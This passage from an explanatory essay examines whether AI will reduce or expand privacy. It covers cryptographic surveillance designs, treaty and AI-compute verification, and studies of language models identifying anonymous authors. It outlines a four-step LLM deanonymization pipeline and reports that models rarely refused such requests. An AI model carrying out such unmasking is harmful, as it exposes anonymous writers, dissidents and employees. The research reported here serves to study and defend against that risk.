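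Garfinkel credited the computer scientist Joshua Kroll with showing in 2016 that an agency could use such proofs to show it was still following an approved procedure without publishing the details. It could also prove that the procedure had certain formal properties, such as meeting a particular definition of fairness, though people would still have to agree on the definition. The proofs wouldn't have been enough in Estonia, where the servers had to run the secret rules. Bogdanov and colleagues thought MPC would have to become much more efficient before it could hide the rules as well as the data.

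### Searching everyone

In the 2021 report Garfinkel described a hypothetical system for searching a whole population's data, based on an idea of Andrew Trask's. He presented it as a limiting case of what might eventually be possible:

1. Technology companies keep their users' data, and no government agency collects it.
2. An agency builds a classifier, a program that estimates from personal data whether someone is involved in a particular crime.
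3. An independent auditor checks that the classifier doesn't wrongly flag more than a permitted share of innocent people, and keeps checking once it is in use.
4. The agency and the companies run the classifier using MPC. The companies don't see how it works, and the agency doesn't see the data.
5. The agency receives only the names of people the classifier finds sufficiently suspicious. It needs a judge's approval to ask for more data about them.

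The public could debate how much suspicion to require for each crime, and could set a lower threshold for more serious ones.

Garfinkel listed several barriers. MPC would make the searches use far more computing resources. People would have to trust the auditor, though zero-knowledge proofs might reduce how much trust they need. The companies would also need to be able to read their users' data, so the system conflicts with end-to-end encryption, one of the few recent gains in institutional privacy. He suggested that a government could instead require people to divide their data among independent bodies solely so that those bodies could search it, but many people would find that harder to accept than the original system.

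He put accuracy first among the barriers, especially for rare crimes such as terrorism. Suppose 500 people in a country of 50 million are plotting attacks, and a classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 plotters | 450 | 50 |
| 49,999,500 other people | About 50,000 | About 49.95 million |

Fewer than 1% of the people flagged are guilty. For half of them to be guilty, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, less than a hundredth of what it was. The auditor would also struggle to check such a low rate, or to confirm that the classifier catches 90% of plotters, because so few known plotters exist to test it on.

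A second test would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it had the same error rates, both tests would flag about 405 plotters and 50 innocent people. But both could easily flag a novelist researching bombs, since the same behaviour would look suspicious each time. The search for the bank robber avoided most of this problem because it started from known crimes at known times, and few innocent people had a reason to be near all three banks.

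### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), which Garfinkel co-wrote, places these examples in a general framework. Structured transparency means precise control over who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. The paper divides it into five components, which the table applies to the search for the bank robber.

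| Component | What it would mean in the phone search |
| --- | --- |
| Input privacy | The agencies can compare phone numbers without reading them |
| Output privacy | Nobody can use the result to work out other people's numbers |
| Input verification | The agencies can confirm that the records came from the phone companies |
| Output verification | An outsider can confirm that the agencies ran the approved search |
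| Flow governance | Nobody can change the search or run another without the required consent |

The framework shows why encryption alone isn't enough to limit what an agency learns. If the agency can keep submitting new searches, it can learn almost anything, one narrow question at a time, without ever seeing the raw data.

Trask and colleagues also identified three obstacles. One, the copy problem, is that once you give someone information, you can't control what they do with it. Another, the bundling problem, is that you often have to reveal extra information to make one fact useful or believable, which is close to what Garfinkel called lumpiness. For example, showing your driving licence at a bar proves your age but also reveals your other details. You can't cut out the date of birth and show only that, because nobody would trust the scrap of card. A digital credential could prove only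 that you are old enough.

The recursive oversight problem is that an overseer who can see everything may abuse that access, so somebody has to watch the overseer. Cryptography helps by letting auditors run specific tests on data they can't read. The paper goes too far in presenting this as a solution, because somebody still has to choose the tests and decide what happens when a government fails one. The paper concedes that nobody can fully solve the copy problem, which is that anyone who receives information can copy and reuse it.

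### Enforcing bad laws

Garfinkel accepted in the 2021 report that even a perfectly accurate search can do harm if the law it enforces is unjust. Privacy-preserving surveillance would be equally effective at enforcing unjust laws, and if privacy concerns are what stop a government from enforcing a bad law, removing them makes things worse. He also thought governments might well expand their powers if such surveillance became practical, and that people could reasonably worry about this even where the laws were just.

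Limiting a search to what the government needs to know protects people only if that need is legitimate. If a state bans sex between men, for example, a search that reveals only who has broken the law still reveals the part of those men's private lives that they most want to hide.

*Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024), a law review article, makes the strongest version of this argument while accepting most of Garfinkel's claims about privacy. A filtered dragnet scans many people's data but shows police only the relevant details about someone who has very probably committed a crime. The article argues that such searches can be more private than ordinary police work, and that banning them would be irresponsible because undetected crime also does great harm. But American law makes too many things criminal, punishes them too harshly, and lets officials choose whom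 to pursue. People can live with such laws largely because police rarely detect most offences. If detection became nearly perfect, almost anyone could face prison whenever an official chose.

Justice William Brennan raised a similar worry in a 1984 Supreme Court dissent, where he imagined police driving through a neighbourhood with a device that could identify every home containing cocaine. The court had approved drug-sniffing dogs partly because they reveal only illegal goods, and Brennan saw that the same reasoning would allow his device. Garfinkel's report suggests that American courts might accept its hypothetical classifier on similar grounds.

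*Filtered Dragnets* proposes that courts allow these searches only if police conduct them even-handedly, and allow arrests only for conduct bad enough to deserve prison. The article calls this agenda "almost embarrassingly" ambitious. Courts would have to narrow the criminal law just as police gained the power to enforce all of it, and governments have little reason to wait for them to do so.

Trask and colleagues acknowledged that their tools are "morally agnostic". Someone could train an algorithm on encrypted browsing data without revealing anything about any individual, then use the results to manipulate people. Privacy technology can enforce a decision about who learns what, but it can't show that the decision was right, so it is better at reducing intrusions that arise from practical necessity than at preventing abuse of power.

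### Inspecting weapons without learning their secrets

Garfinkel ended the 2018 talk by applying the same reasoning to treaties. Countries often won't sign an agreement unless they can check that others are keeping it, but inspections can expose secrets. Inspectors who visit chemical plants may learn valuable business information, and those who watch a country dismantle a weapon may learn how it was designed. If inspections would reveal too many secrets, countries may reject a treaty that would have benefited all of them.

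Physicists have proposed a way to verify a nuclear warhead without revealing its design, which Garfinkel's report describes as a physical zero-knowledge proof. In outline, an inspector checks whether an object has the same internal structure as a warhead already accepted as genuine by passing neutrons through it onto a grid of detectors. The neutron counts alone would reveal the design, so the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. If a genuine warhead should add 300 at one detector and 650 at another, the owner loads 700 and 350, and both finish at 1,000. If the object matches, the inspector sees a uniform grid, which reveals nothing about the design. The inspector also chooses at random which set of loaded detectors to use on which object, so the owner can't prepare a special set to disguise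 a fake.

Zero-knowledge methods can show that a particular object is a warhead while hiding what inspectors don't need to know, but they can't show that a country has no other warheads. Garfinkel warned that proving something doesn't exist is much harder, because the proof has to cover everywhere it might be. Zero-knowledge methods don't help inspectors find sites they haven't been told about.

### Verifying agreements about AI

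The same difficulty arises with agreements to limit or test powerful AI systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews to examine how countries could check each other's compliance while keeping models, data and code confidential. It considers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country had described its declared projects accurately and had no undeclared ones.

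For declared projects, devices attached to the chips could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with what the country said it was doing. Inspectors could also rerun part of the work on a small set of computers that both sides had secured, and check whether the results matched. Power meters could help them estimate how much computing a data centre had done, and so whether the declared projects accounted for all of it. Security features built into the chips could provide another check. Finding hidden data centres would depend more on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies, supplemented by satellite images.

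Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to address every difficulty they identified, but many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. They expect that countries will be able to evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that low-tech methods will probably be critical if countries need verification soon. Those methods offer less control over what inspectors learn, because an employee who agrees to talk about one project can reveal a lot about others. The paper also recommends building AI data centres away from military sites and other data centres, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets.

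These are research plans rather than working systems, and they assume that dangerous projects will need large concentrations of chips. If developers learn to train powerful models on small groups of chips connected over the internet, governments may monitor many more computers. Governments may also decide against the most private method available, as Estonia's tax board did. But countries have more bargaining power than Estonian companies had, because they can refuse to sign a treaty if they think its inspections are too intrusive.

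## What are the strongest reasons to expect less privacy?

Few people seem to have replied to Garfinkel's essay in print. The main direct criticism is the LessWrong comment that how much privacy you want depends on how much other people have. That comment concerns his account of history more than his hopes for AI. The most serious objections to those hopes come from people who weren't responding to him. Some have shown how much AI can work out from what people have already made public. Others doubt that governments and companies want to know less about us, even if technology makes that possible.

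### What AI can infer

Garfinkel granted that AI makes analysis cheaper, and asked his audience to imagine a state doing what the Stasi did for a hundredth of the cost. He also thought AI could make information lumpier, in that sharing one seemingly harmless fact may let a machine infer many others.

His example was a study of Facebook Likes, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). The researchers gave 86,220 volunteers a 100-question personality test and trained a model to predict the results from the pages each person had liked. The predictions correlated with the test scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for judgments by the volunteers' Facebook friends. Garfinkel reported the headline result, that the model did as well as a spouse when it had about 300 Likes. But a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 31% of the variation in people's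 scores, and the model beat the friends partly because their judgments weren't very accurate either.

Language models can still be bad at inferring personal traits. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that six leading models often misjudged an author's age, although it used only three short texts on one topic. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) examined what chatbots could report about users from their conversations. About 86% of the answers about interests scored highly, but only half of those about place of origin did.

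Models have become much better at recognising who wrote something. In spring 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7, and it named her. As she described in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, it also identified her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. She got the same result on a friend's computer, so the model wasn't reading her account details. It failed to identify friends who had published little under their own names, though some of its wrong guesses were other members of the same social circle.

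Stevens (2026) reports in *Claude knows who you are* that Claude also reliably identified him, though he considers himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet. One of Piper's readers suggested that the model guessed her so readily because she was known for playing this game with AI, but that can't explain Stevens's result.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Each model was given one text at a time, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly named who wrote 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. That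 matters most to people who use a second, anonymous account for things they don't want linked to their main one.

| Author | Share of texts Fable 5.2 attributed correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Reddit user with no other activity in that forum in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit user with 1–50 posts there | 13% |
| Reddit user with more than 500 posts there | 69% |
| Fiction writer with no profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |
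| Fiction writer with 1,000–10,000 Goodreads ratings | 50% |
| Fiction writer with more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |

The table supports the claim that people who have written little in public are fairly safe for now. This is narrower than Mills's claim in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that most people have little to worry about. Someone can answer questions on a programming forum every day without being famous, yet Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of comments on Reddit's C++ forum.

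The model's errors protect people less than the averages suggest, because its reported confidence is usually low when it is wrong. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of its answers were wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. Anyone trying to unmask people can therefore ignore the uncertain answers.

People who write too little for a model to recognise their style may still reveal who they are through what they mention. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and remove names and links. AI agents then searched the web for each person. They identified 226 correctly, got 25 wrong and gave no name for almost all the others. This cost $1 to $4 per person. The researchers could check the answers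 because all 338 users had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so these users were probably less careful than people who want to stay hidden.

For larger searches, the same researchers built a cheaper system that works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts identifying details from each person's posts.
2. The system converts these details into lists of numbers and finds the known profiles whose numbers are most similar.
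3. A more capable model compares the closest candidates and picks the likeliest.
4. The system estimates its confidence and gives no answer if that is too low.

The system matched 45% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile when its threshold was set so that 99% of its answers were right. An older method matched 0.1%. Lermen and colleagues noted that a skilled human investigator would spot the same clues, but that AI changes the cost. The first of Garfinkel's worries has come true quickly.

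MPC can't prevent any of this. It hides data from the computers that process it, but anyone can already read a public comment or photograph a face in the street. People who have their own copy of the data have no reason to use a protocol that would hide it from them.

Rewriting text with AI helps somewhat to hide who wrote it. Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of each text while keeping its meaning. This cut the success rate on private reviews from about 41% to 15%, but on Reddit comments Opus 5.5's success rate fell only from 17% to 10%. For 34 stories by authors very familiar to the model, Opus 5.5 identified 32 authors before the rewriting and 27 or 28 afterwards, because the content, as well as the style, can reveal who wrote a text.

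More targeted rewriting may work better. The system in *I Am No One* (2026) profiles an author's habits, then removes them. On one dataset, it cut a standard score for identifying authors from 66 to 26, while ordinary paraphrasing cut it only to 53. Its model can run on a personal computer, so a writer needn't send the original to an AI company. But no rewriting tool can disguise what someone has already posted, or hide a revealing fact that the message is meant to convey.

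Garfinkel could reply that much inference depends on data that companies would no longer hold. A dating app that used MPC would have no readable swipes to analyse. This is a good answer for searches, purchases and other private activity, but it doesn't help with public writing, where the best protection is to have written little or to disguise what you write next.

### Power and incentives

Garfinkel hoped that if institutions could provide services without readable data, they would lose their main excuse for collecting it. But a company might still want the data in case it becomes useful later. Garfinkel acknowledged in a note that AI adds a reason to keep it, since some systems need personal data for training. *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?*, an essay written independently of his, argues that a central database is dangerous even if no hacker ever gets in, because competition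 will tempt AI companies to train on everything they have.

Customers don't put much pressure on companies to stop collecting their data. Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *Preparing for Less Privacy*, observed that products designed for privacy were gaining users from a small base, while the Firefox browser had fallen from a peak of 32% of the market to 3%. Firefox's decline has other causes, so this is weak evidence that privacy alone doesn't sell a product very well. Schneier (2026) summarises the legal scholar Daniel Solove's argument that giving people control over their own data is the wrong approach. Solove would instead hold companies responsible for harm, much as governments do with food and drug makers.

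Governments already hold far more information than they can read. According to the summary of McKenzie's podcast *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity*, American banks send the Treasury's financial crimes unit about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year, and officials read almost none of them. Immigration agents search the database of these reports about a million times a year. The shortage of readers has protected most of the people in the reports, and AI could remove that protection by reading them, even if the government collected no new records.

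Agencies also find new uses for systems they already have. Many American police departments use roadside cameras from the company Flock to read number plates. Schneier cites a 404 Media investigation which found that police had also used them to look for people at least hundreds of times, with searches such as "person on skateboard". Some searches mentioned a person's race or signs of their political affiliation.

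A dispute in 2026 showed how strongly a government may resist limits on its use of AI. Anthropic was willing to let the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) use Claude in military operations, but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without human involvement. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), the department demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use, then labelled the company a security risk, and a $200 million contract collapsed.

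In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic over its designation as a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

"Every lawful use" covers a lot of surveillance, because American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The department's demand doesn't prove, however, that it planned to spy on Americans en masse. Guariglia (2026) explains in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that the court found the government had punished the company for protected speech. The ruling protects a supplier that objects to surveillance, but the government can still look for one that doesn't object.

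The dispute prompted *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, a 2026 essay that predicts much less privacy and discusses how to live with it. It argues that people's idea of a reasonable search depends partly on cost. Police don't watch every street corner because they can't afford to, but cameras and AI make that affordable. Like Garfinkel's 2018 talk, the essay also warns that technology could make small groups more dangerous. It predicts that fears of terrorism and war will bring in mass surveillance, and that less urgent uses will follow.

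The essay says that when AI exposes something people used to hide, a society can accept those people, exclude them, or pretend not to know. Its main example is homosexuality, which it argues Americans came to accept partly because more of them learned that they knew gay people. It recommends that societies tolerate more harmless deviance, bring laws into line with how people behave, and use surveillance to catch officials who abuse it.

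Flock's cameras fit the prediction that new uses follow old ones. The advice is harder to follow because the surveillance may well arrive first, which is also the problem with the proposal to reform criminal law before allowing filtered dragnets. Acceptance is also easiest to recommend to people the majority already tolerates. One commenter objected that an opinion people share proudly today might be taboo in 15 years, when the record of it will still exist.

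Kaufman gives similar advice to individuals. In January 2023 he thought that within ten years people would probably be making wide use of systems that could extract a great deal from everything anyone had done in public. He therefore treats even nominally private things as if they might become public. He thinks relying on privacy is risky, but he doesn't claim that everyone should live this way or that less privacy would be harmless. The experiments on anonymous authors suggest that he was right about the technology and that it arrived sooner than he expected. His approach works best for people who have little to fear from exposure.

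Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a 2025 paper led from Oxford, want AI researchers to help people resist surveillance. They call for privacy techniques, methods for explaining AI's decisions, and tools that let citizens confuse surveillance systems, for example by scrambling faces in images. They argue that differential privacy, which adds noise to data, would make mass surveillance less rewarding. But a government that wants to find dissidents won't choose to add noise to its own data. They also concede that neither encryption nor differential privacy can stop a state from making people install cameras.

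Privacy technology protects people better when it is in place before anyone tries to abuse their data. Google, for example, can't search location history it no longer holds, whoever is in government. Regulation is also easier when a working alternative exists. Lawmakers can hardly ban a company from collecting data it needs to provide a popular service, but if a competitor provides the same service without the data, they can ask why other companies need it. This is probably the best defence of Garfinkel's focus on practical necessity, though it still depends on lawmakers being willing to raise the issue.

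### Will AI improve social privacy?

Garfinkel loosely expected AI to increase social privacy, mainly because earlier technologies had. He pointed out that people with disabilities often have to let carers and assistants into intimate parts of their lives. With software that describes their surroundings, a blind person doesn't have to ask someone else to read their post. Search engines already let people look up sensitive subjects privately, and chatbots have since made it possible to describe a rash, a debt or a failing marriage at length and get a detailed reply without anyone you know finding out.

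He also foresaw that people might photograph a stranger and use facial recognition to find other pictures of that person online. Public face-search websites now offer this. In 2024 two Harvard students connected one to a pair of camera glasses and identified people they passed.

Garfinkel didn't mention author identification, which may do more harm to social privacy because much of the gain he described came from anonymous forums. A member of a religious community who explores doubts online now has to worry that a relative could identify them by pasting their posts into a chatbot. Piper expects employers to be able to do the same with anonymous workplace reviews within a year or two. The companies' safeguards rarely block such requests. In tests by Desai and colleagues, even the models that refused most often turned down fewer than 2% of them.

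Garfinkel thought social norms could help protect privacy. His example was Google Glass, an early pair of camera glasses that failed partly because people considered its wearers jerks. But he noted that norms are weaker when violations are hard to detect. You may notice someone pointing a camera at you, but you won't know that a colleague has asked a chatbot who wrote your anonymous post.

Most people probably still gain more from being able to ask questions privately than they lose from the new risk of being identified by their writing. Almost everyone has something embarrassing to ask, but models can most easily identify people who have written a great deal in public. The balance is worse for people who rely on anonymity to discuss something dangerous, and it will get worse for others if models come to need less text to identify a writer.

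People who ask ChatGPT something to avoid asking a friend keep the secret from the friend, but they lose some privacy from institutions. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days, so users lost the ability to erase what they had told ChatGPT. It applied to most consumer accounts, and OpenAI had to keep saving new conversations until late September.

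Removing names from such records may not be enough to protect people. Anthropic published partly redacted interviews that its AI had conducted with 125 scientists about their work. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the interviews and believe it correctly identified nine scientists, mostly from the research they described.

People can avoid this trade by running a chatbot on their own computer, which keeps their questions from both their friends and the company. The models that fit on a home computer are less capable than the best ones, so users have to decide how much privacy they would give up for a better answer.
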